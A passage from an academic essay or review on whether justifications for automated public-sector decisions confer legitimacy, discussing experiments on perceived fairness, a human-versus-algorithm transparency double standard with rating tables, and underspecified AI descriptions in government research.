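A more basic objection is that a justification can persuade people to accept an illegitimate decision. Suppose the loan fund scores people by postcode with no legal basis, as in the earlier example. A polite, specific letter to every refused applicant might persuade more of them to accept its decisions, but it wouldn't give the fund the right to decide that way.

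The experiments give some reason for concern. In the German study, a sentence that only mentioned the "applicable regulations" gave people no information, yet it raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by about a quarter as much as a specific reason did. For human decisions, the increase was nearly half that from a specific reason. In the university case, people rated the empty sentence about as highly as the specific reasons when a person had made the decision.

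*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* found that consumers gained a false sense of understanding merely from believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A public body that offers explanations on request might therefore gain acceptance from people who never ask for them.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht also discuss the danger that officials may invent good reasons after the decision, which they call window-dressing. They answer with Daniel Naurin's research on lobbyists in the European Union, who have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. This is only partly reassuring, because a lobbyist usually faces officials who know the subject and can argue back, whereas a refused applicant often can't tell whether the reason in her letter is true.

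Even an honest official could give an applicant the wrong reason for a decision if the letter they sign contains a post-hoc explanation of how a neural network made it.

A convincing reply to the objection would first have to show that people distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Researchers could send some participants a lawful reason that matches the applicant's file, and others a reason that is unlawful or contradicts the file. If the bad reason made the decision seem less legitimate than no reason at all, that would be evidence that justifications help people judge. The German study only hints at this. Specific reasons worked much better than empty ones, so people did respond to the content, but they could not check it.

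The reply also requires someone who can check how the decision in the letter was made. An auditor could test whether the stated reason really affected the result, and a court could decide whether the fund may use postcodes. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht leave room for both, but then the case for accepting the letter depends partly on checks by people who see more than the applicant does. In the SyRI case, even the judges couldn't see the model, so they couldn't confirm what the government told them about it.

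### Do people ask more of machines than of officials?

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many demands for transparent AI set a higher standard than people apply to human decision-makers. We usually accept a person's reasons without asking how their neurons produced them, and Zerilli and his colleagues think similar explanations should often be enough from a machine. If they are right, this supports public bodies giving justifications for AI decisions instead of releasing code.

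*The Human Black-Box* tested whether people apply a double standard. In three experiments with about 200 people each, participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. They then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent the decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information.

| Decision | Transparency demanded of a person | Transparency demanded of an algorithm |
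|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending, used to set a sentence | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Screening of job applicants' videos | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Medical diagnosis from images | 5.43 | 5.77 |

People demanded more from the algorithm than from the human in every case, but their demands on the judge, the recruiter and the radiologist were also above the middle of the scale.

To look for a cause, the researchers then told half of 400 participants that ordinary people are good at assessing whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the other half that they are very bad at it. They asked the participants how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm makes this assessment. The participants then tried to explain the process step by step, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck, and rated their understanding again.

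| | Understanding before explaining (1 to 7) | Understanding after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, "people are good at this" | 4.64 | 3.26 |
| Algorithm, "people are good at this" | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Judge, "people are very bad at this" | 3.76 | 3.29 |
| Algorithm, "people are very bad at this" | 3.99 | 3.08 |

People who thought they could do the task themselves at first assumed that they understood the judge better than the algorithm. After trying to explain how she decides, they claimed to understand her no better. Those who had learned that people are bad at the task didn't make this assumption to begin with. The likely explanation is that people imagine how they would decide and assume that another person does much the same, which they can't easily do with software.

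The double standard therefore rests partly on a mistake about people. We could ask more of officials rather than less of machines. The German results suggest that people would welcome this, because giving specific reasons made human decisions seem fairer too.

There are also good reasons to treat officials and AI systems differently. A prejudiced official affects the cases on her own desk, while the same fault in a national system can affect everyone who applies. A lawyer can question an official about her reasons and compare her answers with the file. Someone can question a chatbot too, but its answers may have little to do with how it reached the decision. These differences justify more testing and closer inspection of an AI system than we would demand of a single official, but they don't require publishing its code.

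People do not always prefer a human decision. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which participants favoured automation in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. People who expect officials to be biased may consider a machine fairer.

### What did people think the "AI" was?

The letters in the German experiment said only that the process was automated. Henning and Langenbach kept the description general because they were studying reactions to automation, not to a particular technology. Some participants may have imagined a simple checklist and others a neural network.

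An authority that uses a checklist can easily tell applicants which condition they failed to meet, but one that uses a neural network may be unable to give a reason that is both as specific and true. It therefore can't assume that honest explanations would raise perceived fairness by the same amount.

Of the 91 papers on AI in government that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed, 50 (55%) described the system in too little detail to place it in one of the review's five classes. This was more common than overgeneralising (41%) or giving a motivation that didn't match the system studied (31%). Rystrøm and colleagues accept that an experiment on public reactions may need a vague phrase such as "AI-based software", but its conclusions can still be too broad.

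These figures may be too low, because a second researcher checked each flagged claim and could remove it from the count but couldn't add new ones. The checks removed 20 of the 148 flagged claims. The review covered the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2025, which may differ from the rest of the field and leave out much recent work.

Only 11 of the 91 papers clearly studied general-purpose systems such as language models, and none studied agents. Research on a chatbot whose every answer an official can review may be of little help in predicting how citizens would judge an agent that contacts several government offices before anyone checks its work.
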